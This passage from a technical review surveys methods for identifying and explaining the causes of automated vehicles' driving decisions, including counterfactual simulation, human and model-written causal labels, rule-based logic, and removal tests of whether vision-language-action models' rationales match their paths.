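XAVI sometimes gave the same cause for different contrasts. It cited vehicle 1 changing lanes and leaving the road both when going straight would have slowed the journey and when it would have led to a collision. The researchers noted that vehicle 1's slowing better explained the delay, while its sudden lane change better explained the collision. XAVI couldn't distinguish these causes because it represented only high-level moves. CEMA improved on this directly with features for speed and acceleration.

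### A language model that questions the simulator

A later system adds the option of removing a vehicle. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that queries a driving simulator over several rounds. The model can add or remove a vehicle, simulate what would happen if a vehicle acted differently at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after each result, then combines what it has found into a final one.

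The researchers tested five language models on ten scenes. Access to the simulator raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% over the baselines for every model. For four of the models, it also made the explanations 23% better at helping a reader predict the vehicle's goal. The reader was another language model, so these figures do not show what passengers would think or learn.

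This approach also has no explicit rule for selecting a cause, whereas CEMA's weights show why it chose one event over another. The language model selects which alternatives to simulate and which results to mention, and its selections may not match people's. If the model never queries the simulator about an event, the simulations can't add that event to the explanation.

### Planning with and without another driver's action

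*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) uses a version of the but-for test to determine whether one driver's action caused another's. The method plans for the second driver twice, once in the scene as it was and once in a scene where the first driver carried on as before. If the plans differ by more than a set amount, the first action counts as a cause of the second.

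The method explains recorded traffic, where the drivers' actual motives are unknown. It estimates them by simulating other actions the driver could have taken and looking for priorities under which the chosen action would have been the best one. The possible priorities include changing lane, keeping a safe distance, driving fast or slowly, and avoiding a collision. The explanation can combine an event with a motive, for example that a driver slowed down because another car overtook them and they cared about safety.

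Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 motorway scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings from Germany. Each scene contained two cars driving close together in one lane and some unrelated vehicles. They assumed that only the two close cars influenced each other, and measured how well the method recovered that link. It found up to 83.5% of the true links. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that were true, was 0.768. One version of the team's earlier method scored higher.

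In another recording, the method correctly identified that two cars had influenced each other, but for a nonsensical reason, since both of its simulated plans had a car veering off the road. A score that counts only correct links would not reveal this flaw.

The method finds contributing causes but does not choose among them. If three other drivers' actions each pass the test, it reports three causal links, and giving a passenger a single answer requires another rule.

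### Following causes backwards

In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rank causes and trace each one back to its own causes. Their system predicts whether a car will keep its lane, move left or move right. It learned a causal graph of 47 variables from the highD recordings. The variables include traffic density, speeds, gaps and the time to a possible collision. The researchers blocked implausible links in advance, so a future lane change, for example, could not cause the current traffic density.

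To explain a prediction, the system looks at the variables with arrows pointing directly to the manoeuvre. It scores each one by its "lift", the difference between the probability of the manoeuvre when the variable is set to its observed value and the baseline probability:

$$\text{lift}=P(\text{manoeuvre}\mid do(X=x))-P(\text{manoeuvre})$$

The $do$ means that the model sets $X$ directly, as in an intervention. In the paper's example, a left lane change has a baseline probability of 0.24. Setting the time to collision with the car ahead to "critical" raises it to 0.43, a lift of 0.19. The system then looks for the cause of the critical time. The car was much faster than the one ahead, which raises the probability of a critical time from 0.18 to 0.62. The explanation is therefore a chain from the speed difference to the collision risk to the lane change. Negative lifts explain why something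 didn't happen. For instance, being in the rightmost lane lowers the probability of a move to the right from 0.28 to 0.08.

Chains like these could help a passenger more than a single measurement, because "the car ahead was much slower" is easier to picture than a short time to collision. But the largest effects in the learned model came from the car's own sideways movement. Changing that movement from "centred" to "moving right" raised the probability of a lane change by about 0.50. Sideways movement is an excellent sign of a lane change, but it is the start of the manoeuvre, not a reason for it. When Manzour and colleagues trained the system only on data from before any sideways movement, the effect of that movement dropped to between 0.07 and 0.09.

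The system predicts what observed vehicles will do but has no access to what made them do it, and the researchers say they don't claim to have established real-world causes. They balanced the training data so that each manoeuvre made up a third of it, although cars on a motorway keep their lane most of the time. This affects the baseline probabilities and therefore the lifts. As with the 2022 predecessor, nobody has tested the explanations on users.

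### The methods on Cases A and B

These methods can select different main causes even when the rules and probabilities are known exactly. The table shows the results of three methods' central calculations for Cases A and B, without smoothing and assuming that each method can vary every event.

| Calculation | Slowing | Gap | Van | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-effect model, $s=0.73$ | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
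| Regression weight from 100 drives, as in CEMA | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Removing one event, as in Howard and colleagues | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lift, as in Manzour and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the regression selects the same main cause as the human formulas in both cases. Lift is much higher for the slowing car in Case A, but it is the same for the van and the ball, because either one raises the probability of braking from 0.55 to 1.

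Like the simple but-for test, removing one event at a time misses both causes of the braking. Removing the van and the ball together would reveal them, but the number of combinations grows quickly in real traffic. A scene with 20 other vehicles already has 190 pairs to test.

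## Selecting a cause with human labels, rules and written rationales

Someone watching a recording of a busy junction can usually tell why the car stopped without testing 190 pairs of other vehicles. Many systems rely on this ability. People mark the causes in recorded drives or write rules for finding them, and software learns from the labels or applies the rules. An annotator can mark both the van and the ball in Case B, which a program that removes one object at a time would miss. However, what annotators mark depends heavily on their instructions.

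### One cause for each stop

Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues (2018) published an early dataset of this kind, the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding*. It covers 104 hours of human driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, which annotators labelled in four layers. The first layer gives the driver's manoeuvre, such as a left turn. The second marks when something on the road made the driver stop or deviate, and the third gives the cause. The fourth marks road users the driver was paying attention to, such as a pedestrian near the lane who might step out.

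The 2018 paper lists four causes of a stop (a sign, a traffic light, congestion and a pedestrian) and one cause of a deviation (a parked car). *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) lists a crossing vehicle as a sixth cause in the same dataset. Ramanishka and colleagues call these "immediate" causes. If a driver waits behind a stopped car before turning left, the cause is "congestion", regardless of why the car in front stopped.

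These categories determine much of the selection in advance. A lane change belongs to the first layer, which has no causes, so neither the slowing car nor the gap in Case A would get a label. In Case B, the van could count as congestion, but no category fits the ball.

For some stops, the dataset also has a box around the object responsible. *DROID* (2021), which uses 630 of these boxes to test software, describes how annotators drew them. Two people each marked the closest object of the type named in the cause label, and a third checked for consistency. If two pedestrians were crossing, the nearer one got the box, even if the driver was waiting for the other.

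Two annotators labelled the drives independently, a third merged their labels, and an expert at Honda reviewed the result. On ten of the 137 drives, the third annotator's behaviour labels agreed with the expert's 98% of the time. That figure isn't specific to causes. It is also weak evidence that people would agree on the main cause of a complicated stop, because the annotators had so few categories to choose from.

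Ramanishka and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise the causes from video and from the car's speed, pedals and steering. They measured average precision, which is 100% if the network ranks every correct frame above every incorrect one. Average precision was 40% to 47% for signs, congestion and traffic lights, but only 7% for parked cars and 2% for pedestrians, which were rare in the data. Signs, congestion and traffic lights all make a driver slow down in a similar way. Because the network received brake pedal data, it may have partly learned to recognise stops rather than their causes.

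### Every road user that might matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested software that predicts where an automated vehicle will go. They deleted every road user that had no influence on the vehicle and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. Deleting a road user that did influence the vehicle would spoil the test, while leaving in an irrelevant one would do little harm, so they asked annotators for long lists of causes.

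The instructions therefore defined a causal agent as one whose presence would influence a human driver "in any way", and labellers were to include any agent they were unsure about. The scenes were 20 seconds long and came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and five people labelled each one. An agent counted as causal if at least one of the five picked it.

Although one labeller's vote was enough to count a road user as causal, only 13% of road users in a scene were causal on average. All five labellers had picked most of these, but 24% had just one vote. The labellers therefore disagreed considerably about which road users influenced the driver at all, even without having to choose the most important one.

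The instructions also said that a road user is not causal if the driver would do the same thing whether or not it was there. This is the but-for test, so if a pedestrian and a cyclist were each blocking the road, a labeller who followed it literally would leave out both, because the driver would still stop for the other. Roelofs and colleagues criticise automatic methods for this failure, and presumably trusted labellers to use common sense. They didn't expect labellers to trace causes through a chain of vehicles, so in a queue of five cars, a labeller only had to mark the one directly in front.

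People's lists appear to be an incomplete guide to what influences a trained model. Deleting every road user that no labeller had picked as a cause changed the models' prediction errors by 25% to 38% of their original size. Part of this change was due to the number deleted. When the researchers deleted only as many of these road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by 0.05 metres on average, compared with 0.15 metres when they deleted the causal ones. The labels therefore identify road users that matter more to the models, but the models also respond to others. In some scenes, for example, they seemed to use parked cars to locate the road.

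### Labels that separate causes from hindsight

Newer systems learn from sentences instead of tags. Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, writes a short rationale and then produces a driving path for about the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the model and its training data. The developers were dissatisfied with earlier collections of written explanations, which gave reasons like "sunny weather" or vaguely advised caution. Annotators had also often seen the whole clip, so they sometimes explained a decision by something that happened after it.

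The developers' alternative is a format called Chain of Causation. A human annotator produces each label as follows:

1. Find the decision. For most reactions, such as braking behind another car, this is half a second before the vehicle begins to respond.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list the "critical components" that may have influenced the decision. These can be objects, traffic lights, signs, the shape of the road, the lanes, the route or the weather.
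3. Watch the next six seconds too. Discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, choose the first decision about speed and the first about steering, with at most one of each. There are seven options for speed, such as yielding, and eight for steering, such as changing lane.
4. Write a rationale that cites only the listed components that led to those decisions, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

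The order of these steps removes backup causes, which the average-effect model can't do by itself. If the vehicle in Case B was already braking for the van when the ball rolled out, an annotator can't name the ball, because it wasn't there in the two seconds before the decision. The drawback is that annotators also can't name an earlier cause, such as a warning sign the vehicle passed ten seconds earlier.

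An annotator who selects one decision can still cite more than one cause. In Case A, the annotator would select "lane change" and could then cite the slowing car, the gap or both. Two rules in the reviewers' checklist favor different answers. Under one, reviewers should send back a rationale that omits a necessary condition, which is a reason to mention the gap. Under the other, headed "proximate cause", they should prefer the immediate cause of the decision over background conditions. In the checklist's example, a vehicle stops at a red light behind another stopped car, and the rationale should cite that car, not the light.

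The developers planned for human-verified labels to make up only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, they gave the video, the vehicle's path and similar instructions to large models such as GPT-5. The labelling model ranked the possible causes by importance and kept those that directly influenced the decision. A language model therefore selected most of the causes in the 700,000 clips used to train Alpamayo-R1.

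### How the developers checked the labels

A second annotator checked every human label, and experienced auditors also examined 10% to 20% of them. To assess the automatic labels, the developers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the driving decision, whether the causal factors were present, and whether the cause explained the decision. GPT-5's assessments agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

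By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form explanations, which is about the size of an increase from 30% to 70%. This is a large improvement, although GPT-5 may overlook the same mistakes in grading that it makes in labelling. The questions also test whether a cause is valid, which is easier than testing whether it is the main one, so "it braked for the van" and "it braked for the ball" could both pass.

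Alpamayo-R1 first learned to imitate these labels. The developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A second model compared each rationale with the reference label and scored it from 0 to 5. Training on these scores raised the average from 3.1 to 4.5, but as a result the share of outputs in which the described action matched the planned path fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

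Adding a reward for agreement between rationale and path raised that share to 0.85 without lowering the reasoning score. This reward only compares actions, so if the vehicle brakes, a rationale that cites the van and one that cites the ball match the path equally well. Training thus encourages Alpamayo-R1 to name the cause that the labeller chose, whether or not that cause influenced its own path. Other researchers have tested this influence directly, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, does affect how it drives.

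The choices built into the labels may spread beyond NVIDIA's own models. In August 2026 the company released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* (2026), it can produce training labels as well as paths and written reasoning. Other developers who train on those labels could unintentionally give their models the same preference for proximate causes.

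### Is the nearest cause the one people would choose?

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the preference for proximate causes more strictly. It adapts the Chain of Causation format to roadworks, where models tend to explain their driving by familiar things like traffic lights and overlook the cones that close the lane. Vision software first lists the objects in each scene. A language model then picks the decision, identifies the causes and writes a sentence of the form "[decision] because [key factors]". Its instructions are to select the most proximate factors instead of listing all the background conditions.

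OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scores each label from 0 to 10 on four criteria, one of which is whether it follows this rule. Jiang and colleagues keep only labels that score at least 8. GPT-5.2 also wrote the labels used for their main results, so in that case it scored its own labels. In a sample of 100 labels, the model and a human agreed on whether 92 of them passed. Most of the scores were high, so some agreement would have occurred by chance. The human applied the same four criteria, so the comparison shows that the model can follow the rule, but not that people would choose the same causes without it.

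"Proximate" can mean nearest in space, latest in time or last in a chain of causes. In a simple chain, people would probably favour the last cause. Suppose a pedestrian steps out one time in twenty and makes the car ahead brake, and the car ahead also brakes one time in ten for some other reason. The ego vehicle brakes whenever the car ahead does. With $s = 0$, the average-effect model scores the car ahead at 1 and the pedestrian at 0.56, because the ego vehicle often brakes without a pedestrian. However, the students who judged chains of mouse hormones gave the distant cause more weight than such models predict.

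A queue at a red light is a harder case for the rule, even though it is the rule's example. In the earlier example, where a red light stops both vehicles, the average-effect model ranked the light well above the car in front, and Omeiza and colleagues' commentary software named only the light in a similar scene. The car in front better explains why the vehicle stopped where it did, but a passenger who asks why it isn't moving probably wants to hear about the light.

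The latest cause can also be the wrong one. In Case A, the car ahead might have been slow for a minute while another vehicle blocked the left lane. Then a gap opens in that lane, and the ego vehicle moves over. A rule based on time selects the gap because it was the last thing to change. Both human formulas would still select the slow car if slow cars are rarer than gaps.

When forty cones close a lane, the nearest is no more responsible than the others, and removing it wouldn't reopen the lane. Most people would give the lane closure as the cause. The annotating model may label the cause as the closure or as "the cone ahead on the left", depending on how it groups the objects.

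The list of objects may also steer the model away from the right cause. It marks an object as "on-path" if it lies within a corridor around the route the vehicle later took. Jiang and colleagues intend this to highlight the objects that matter, but when a vehicle moves over to avoid an obstacle, that obstacle can end up outside the corridor. In Case A, the slowing car might count as peripheral because the ego vehicle left its lane. The model can still choose peripheral objects, but the marking gives it information about the future in a step that otherwise withholds it.

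### What the rationales do for driving

Both teams report that training on rationales improves driving. The table shows how far the predicted paths were from the recorded ones. The Alpamayo-R1 figures are for the best of six predicted paths in difficult scenes. An action label is a short description of the movement, such as "steer left".

| What the model learned to produce | *Alpamayo-R1* (metres) | Jiang and colleagues (pixels) |
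|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.994 | 12.10 |
| Path and action labels | 0.928 | – |
| Path and rationale | 0.868 | 11.87 |
| Path, rationale and action label | – | 11.01 |

The rationales reduced Alpamayo-R1's error by about 13%, but action labels that gave no causes achieved about half of that reduction. Jiang and colleagues credit their rationales with a 9% reduction, but the rationales alone account for only 2%. The rest came when the model also had to state how it would steer. Much of the benefit could therefore come from having the model state its action, whatever cause the text gives for it. The rationales did, however, lower the share of predicted paths that hit an obstacle from 14.7% to 12.3%.

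Alpamayo-R1 also drove in 75 difficult simulated scenes. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version trained only on paths. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

None of these experiments replaced the proximate cause, such as a stopped car, with a different one, such as the red light. They show that having some explanation helps, but can't show that a model drives better when its labels name the main cause. A label could also be good for training without matching what a passenger would say.

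Speed is another reason to name few causes. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path, and the usual limit is about 100. It spends 70 of those milliseconds writing a rationale of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so a rationale twice as long would bring the total to about 170. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses the same kind of constraint in newer models. People who rated explanations of driving preferred those that mentioned more causes, but a vehicle that writes its reasons before it acts may not have time to include them. It could write a fuller explanation afterwards, but that text would play no part in choosing the path.

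The fixed list of decisions also limits the explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses the list to sort rationales by Alpamayo 1.5, and reports that three of the steering decisions are missing from its collection because they rarely or never appear in the model's rationales. One of these is abandoning a manoeuvre, so a passenger who wonders why the vehicle started to change lane and then went back is unlikely to have that decision explained.

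### Scene patterns with four truth values

Rules can also select causes without any training. *Automatic Cause Determination in Road Scene Understanding* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIDLOGIC, a program that looks for known patterns in a scene. It starts from a graph that records each object's position relative to the ego vehicle, using terms like "close" and "very close" instead of exact distances. The patterns include a pedestrian on the road, a stopped vehicle in front and a stop sign. So far, the program explains only why a vehicle is standing still when it would otherwise drive straight on, so it can't explain the lane change in Case A.

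CAIDLOGIC gives each possible cause one of four truth values, from a logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap designed for incomplete or conflicting information:

- T: the evidence supports the cause.
- F: the evidence counts against it.
- B: the evidence does both.
- N: there is no evidence either way.

The program examines up to ten video frames before the stop. Every candidate starts at N, and a matching pattern changes it to T. If another frame gives the same candidate an F, the two combine to make B, which no further frame can change. Belmecheri and colleagues call this way of combining evidence "gullibility". The cautious alternative, "consensus", would leave every candidate at N, because in their table N combined with anything is still N.

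In one example, the car stops with a static object on the road and a pedestrian nearby. The object gets T and the pedestrian gets B. An invented sequence shows how the rule could produce these labels. Suppose the object matches its pattern in every frame, so it goes from N to T and stays there. The pedestrian matches in one frame, which gives T, but counts as a false cause in the next, perhaps after stepping back onto the pavement. That gives F, which combines with the earlier T to make B.

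Belmecheri and colleagues explain the pedestrian's B differently, by saying that the pedestrian "is not the main cause". But a cause can be minor without being doubtful. The gap in Case A is a minor cause under both human formulas, although nobody doubts that the lane change needed it. The rule for combining evidence works on one candidate at a time, so only the patterns themselves could lower the pedestrian's value on the grounds that the object mattered more.

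The program also joins its causes with "and", and in this logic "T and B" evaluates to B. The whole explanation therefore counts as both true and false, even though the static object is a clear cause.

Belmecheri and colleagues tested CAIDLOGIC on ten scenes chosen at random from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives:

| Scene | Causes found |
|---|---|
| 63, 72, 198, 201, 206 | None |
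| 174 | Stopped car (T) |
| 177 | Stopped truck (T) |
| 263 | Stopped car (T), stopped truck (T) |
| 26 | Traffic cone (B) |
| 268 | Two stopped cars (T), barrier (B) |

In scene 26 the cone is the only candidate, so its B can only indicate doubt, not that something else was the main cause.

All ten results match the causes that the researchers identified by hand, but the researchers used the same graph as the program. If a vehicle stopped for something the graph didn't contain, the researchers and the program would both miss it, which may be why half of the scenes yielded no cause. The test therefore shows that the program applies its patterns correctly, but not that it finds what made the vehicle stop.

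An empty result can still be more useful than a wrong one. An investigator who learns that no known pattern fits will look further, but might stop after reading a plausible sentence that wrongly cites a distant pedestrian. Annotators using the Chain of Causation checklist can likewise mark a cause as "unobserved".

When CAIDLOGIC finds several causes, it lists them without ranking. In scene 263, the car matched in the first frame and the truck matched six frames later, closer to the moment the program was explaining. A rule that selected the latest cause would choose the truck. In scene 268, sorting by truth value would rank both stopped cars above the barrier but leave the cars tied.

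## Testing whether the named cause moved the vehicle

People who watch a recording can all agree on why a car stopped and still be wrong about what its software responded to. Suppose an automated vehicle stops at a red light behind another car. Most people would name the light as the cause, but the software may have missed the light and reacted only to the car in front. The explanation "I stopped for the red light" would then be human-like, because it names the cause a person would name, but not faithful. A passenger who believed it would expect the vehicle to stop at the next red light even with no car ahead. Conversely, a vehicle that brakes for a shadow and reports the shadow gives a faithful explanation that few people would have guessed.

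Training a model on human labels makes its explanations more human-like but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a model can write good reasons and drive good paths without any connection between the two.

The main way to check whether a candidate cause produced the action is to remove that cause from the scene and see whether the action changes. This applies the but-for test to the software.

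### Masking one road user at a time

Researchers first used the removal of road users to find what human drivers were responding to, a task they called risk-object identification. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, they trained a neural network to predict from about a second of video whether the driver would "go" or "stop". When the network predicted a stop, they masked one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and ran the network again. They named as the cause the road user whose removal gave "go" the highest score.

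The table gives the percentage of cases in which this choice matched the object that annotators had marked, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the two boxes had to overlap.

| Reason for the stop | Random choice | 2020 method | *DROID* (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1 | 43.0 | 32.5 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1 | 27.0 | 12.9 |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4 | 39.8 | 28.4 |
| Congestion | 5.5 | 81.0 | 57.5 |

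The 2021 figures are lower at least partly because the researchers used one network for all four situations instead of the four they had trained earlier. They also compared removal with picking the road user that the network weighted most. Removal did better for crossing vehicles (32.5% against 25.0%), but the two methods scored almost the same for congestion (57.5% against 57.4%).

These scores measure agreement with human annotators, because the annotators' labels served as the correct answers. If the network had relied on a different pedestrian from the one the annotators marked, a removal test that correctly identified that pedestrian would have been scored as wrong.

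In one scene from the 2020 study, a group of pedestrians was crossing, and masking any one of them gave "go" a high score. The researchers saw that this couldn't be right, since the driver would still have stopped for the others. They suspected that the mask also weakened the network's view of the people nearby. When they painted out each pedestrian by hand instead, the scores fell. Most people would say that these pedestrians caused the stop, but the test had agreed with them only because the masking was flawed.

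### Erasing objects from Alpamayo's view

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that plans its own path. They call the method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They chose a crowded frame from each of 210 nuScenes street scenes, then used an image generator to erase one object at a time and fill in a plausible background. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

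Alpamayo 1 produces several random paths for each image, so the researchers averaged them and measured how far the average path moved:

$$AD=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}}-\bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\right\|$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the average position at time step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Lights that the software recognised as red mattered more than green ones (0.76 against 0.23 metres). So far this looks like sensible driving, although fire hydrants came second only to buses, at 0.54 metres. (There were only 17 of them.)

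The results within individual scenes were much stranger, and Panda and colleagues write that such cases seem to be typical. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the vehicle's path, and a ball-shaped fixture at the roadside ranked above someone crossing the road.

They may be right, but the rankings were also unstable. Across three runs of the model with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there, and only 6% of all objects kept their exact rank. If two runs on the same unedited image can differ by 0.4 metres, a shift of that size means little, and some of the odd top-ranked objects could be noise. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one 49% of the time, about what chance would produce.

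Object size also makes the ranking harder to interpret. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the next one 13,932. Large vehicles may well influence the model more, but erasing them also changes more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would help separate the two effects.

The averages for whole classes of object are therefore more believable than the ranking in any one scene, but a passenger who wants to know about one particular stop needs the ranking for that scene.

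### Removing the object that the model names

Panda and colleagues tested every object, regardless of what the model wrote. Manalu and colleagues instead chose the object named in a model's rationale as the reason for its action. They erased that object from every camera view and frame in which it appeared, then had the model write a new rationale and plan a new path. They tested Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model.

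The new rationales stopped naming the erased object, which shows that the text depends on what is in the images. The planned paths didn't always change with the rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

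The researchers also kept the images unchanged and rewrote the rationale, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", to see whether the path would change. Changing the rationale's meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. For AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, the figure averaged about 3%. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect on those two models, about 16%, so having some text mattered more to them than its meaning.

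Manalu and colleagues treat an explanation as a failure if the vehicle's path does not depend on the text. That seems too strict for an explanation that only has to name the cause. If a pedestrian makes the model brake and also makes it write "pedestrian", the explanation names the right cause, even if the text had no influence on the braking. Rewriting the text tests whether it affects the path, but only removing the pedestrian tests whether the pedestrian does. Still, if the path does not depend on the text, there is one less reason to trust the text, because nothing forces the two to agree.

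Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its rationale in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on a different set of recordings. I would not assume that the other 84 Alpamayo-1.5 scenes were all plain contradictions.

The researchers looked only at the vehicle's endpoint. On a road that bends right, a vehicle that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it was heading.

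### Active, dormant and distracting objects

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, built a large test of whether models can tell which objects matter. They sort everything visible in a nuScenes scene into three groups:

- An *active* object influences the vehicle. Without it during the previous two seconds, the vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading would be different.
- A *dormant* object has no influence yet but could gain it within half a second, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.
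- A *distractor* is visible but does neither, such as a car parked well out of the way.

They produced 7,285 questions from these groups, most of them yes-or-no. Some concern what is influencing the vehicle now. Others concern whether it would have behaved differently without a certain object, or whether one object alone would have been enough.

An object counts as "active" if removing it would have changed the vehicle's action. The recorded drives could not be rerun without the object, so Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, judged what would have happened and drew a graph of the influences in each scene. People then reviewed all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46% of them, most often by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. Language models followed fixed rules to write the questions and answers from the corrected graphs.

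As a further check, an annotator answered 365 of the questions without seeing the official answers and disagreed with three of those answers. Two annotators also labelled 50 scenes independently. Their agreement was high on the three groups (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but lower on telling dormant objects from the rest (0.63). The answers therefore carefully record what people think influenced the vehicle.

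The graphs are less useful as a record of the *main* cause, because each link has a type and a status but no strength. The link types largely determine what is primarily allowing a turn, since only signals and signs can have the type "grants proceed". If two active cars both slowed the vehicle, the link types would not show which was the main cause. The rules do narrow the causes in one case. When a pedestrian is already holding the vehicle back, they drop the link from the crosswalk, which leaves the pedestrian as the cause.

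### Good answers and good driving

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Four driving models scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing. On the questions closest to causal selection, the models did little better than guessing, which would score about 50%. They averaged 57.5% on whether an object was necessary for the vehicle's behaviour and 54.0% on whether it was sufficient.

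Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in the predicted path (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. Because the analysis compares models with each other, it also can't show whether any one model's path depends on the causes it names.

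A more direct test used 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The researchers told a model, for example, that the light had been red, and checked whether its path changed accordingly. ORION's path stayed essentially the same 98.7% of the time. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path in the right direction 48.7% of the time. But the researchers described the change only in words, while the images still showed the original scene, so following the images instead of the words was not clearly a mistake.

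The researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's rationale with five others, including an instruction to brake for a red light, and its path didn't change. However, Manalu and colleagues found a moderate effect, and *VLADriveBench* reports that the model's reasoning does affect its driving. These broader studies are stronger evidence, because the replacement test used a single scene, in which the vehicle was accelerating through a green light.

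### Why removal can't pick the main cause

Even a perfect removal test would have trouble with Cases A and B. Like the simple but-for test, it rules out both the van and the ball as causes in Case B, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Real scenes have the same structure. *DROID* describes a driver waiting behind a stopped car at a red light. Annotators mark the car as the cause, but without it the driver would still have waited because of the light. Panda and colleagues mention a person on a crosswalk in front of two red lights, where any one of the three is enough reason to stop.

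Removing objects in combination would detect such causes, but it is slow. One test in *DROID* took about 0.15 seconds on the hardware of the time, so a scene with 20 objects would take 3 seconds for single removals, about 29 seconds for all pairs and nearly 3 minutes for all groups of three. Chembu and colleagues avoid the problem with a rule that keeps both links when two objects independently constrain the vehicle. The rule is sensible, but it departs from their definition of "active", under which neither object would count as active.

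Case A has the opposite problem. Removing either cause keeps the vehicle in its lane, so the two tie. The gap is also empty space, so the tester can remove it only by adding a car to the left lane. A method that only erases objects will never test the gap, and will name the slowing car by default. People would probably choose the slowing car too, but the method would have reached that answer without comparing the two causes.

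Measuring how far the path moves breaks the tie, but not in a way that helps. Suppose the lane change takes the vehicle 3.5 metres to the left. If the car ahead had not slowed, the vehicle would have carried on in its own lane at the same speed and ended up 3.5 metres from the original endpoint. If a car had filled the gap, the vehicle would have had to brake behind the slow car. Say it ends up 12 metres further back. The distance is then

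$$\sqrt{3.5^2+12^2}=12.5 \text{ metres}$$

and the gap comes out as the larger cause by far. Both formulas for human judgment favour the slowing car, because slowing is rarer. Path distance reflects how drastic the alternative manoeuvre would be and takes no account of how usual each cause is. Removal is therefore better suited to finding the contributing causes, which a formula based on human judgments could then rank.

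### What an edit leaves behind

Manalu and colleagues rejected edits that left traces of the erased object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights. To choose their editing software, they had five people rate the results of three programs. The highest-rated program, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5, so its images look natural to people. But a neural network may still react to details that people don't notice, and its path could then change because of the edit rather than because the object is missing.

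Panda and colleagues blacked out every camera except the front one and gave Alpamayo 1 a single still image. This kept the comparison simple but made even the unedited scenes differ from normal driving.

The vehicle's recent movement, which these models also receive as input, can contain other traces of the removed object. Manalu and colleagues left the movement record unchanged. If the vehicle had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the record still shows the braking after the pedestrian is removed, and the model may keep braking, in which case the test would miss a real cause.

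Timing causes a similar error. A vehicle may be halfway through a turn because of a green light it has just passed, but erasing the light at that point changes nothing. Chembu and colleagues distinguish causes that still hold the vehicle to its course from causes that only set it going. For the second kind, they imagine the cause missing from the whole approach, which can't be done in a test on one still image.

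### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Explanations would be easier to check if every good driving model relied on the same causes. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that are equally good at linking objects to a vehicle's actions also give the same explanations. They trained 100 models based on decision trees and 116 neural networks on nuScenes scenes. They kept the models that reached at least 95% of the best performance of their type, which were all 100 tree models and 32 of the networks.

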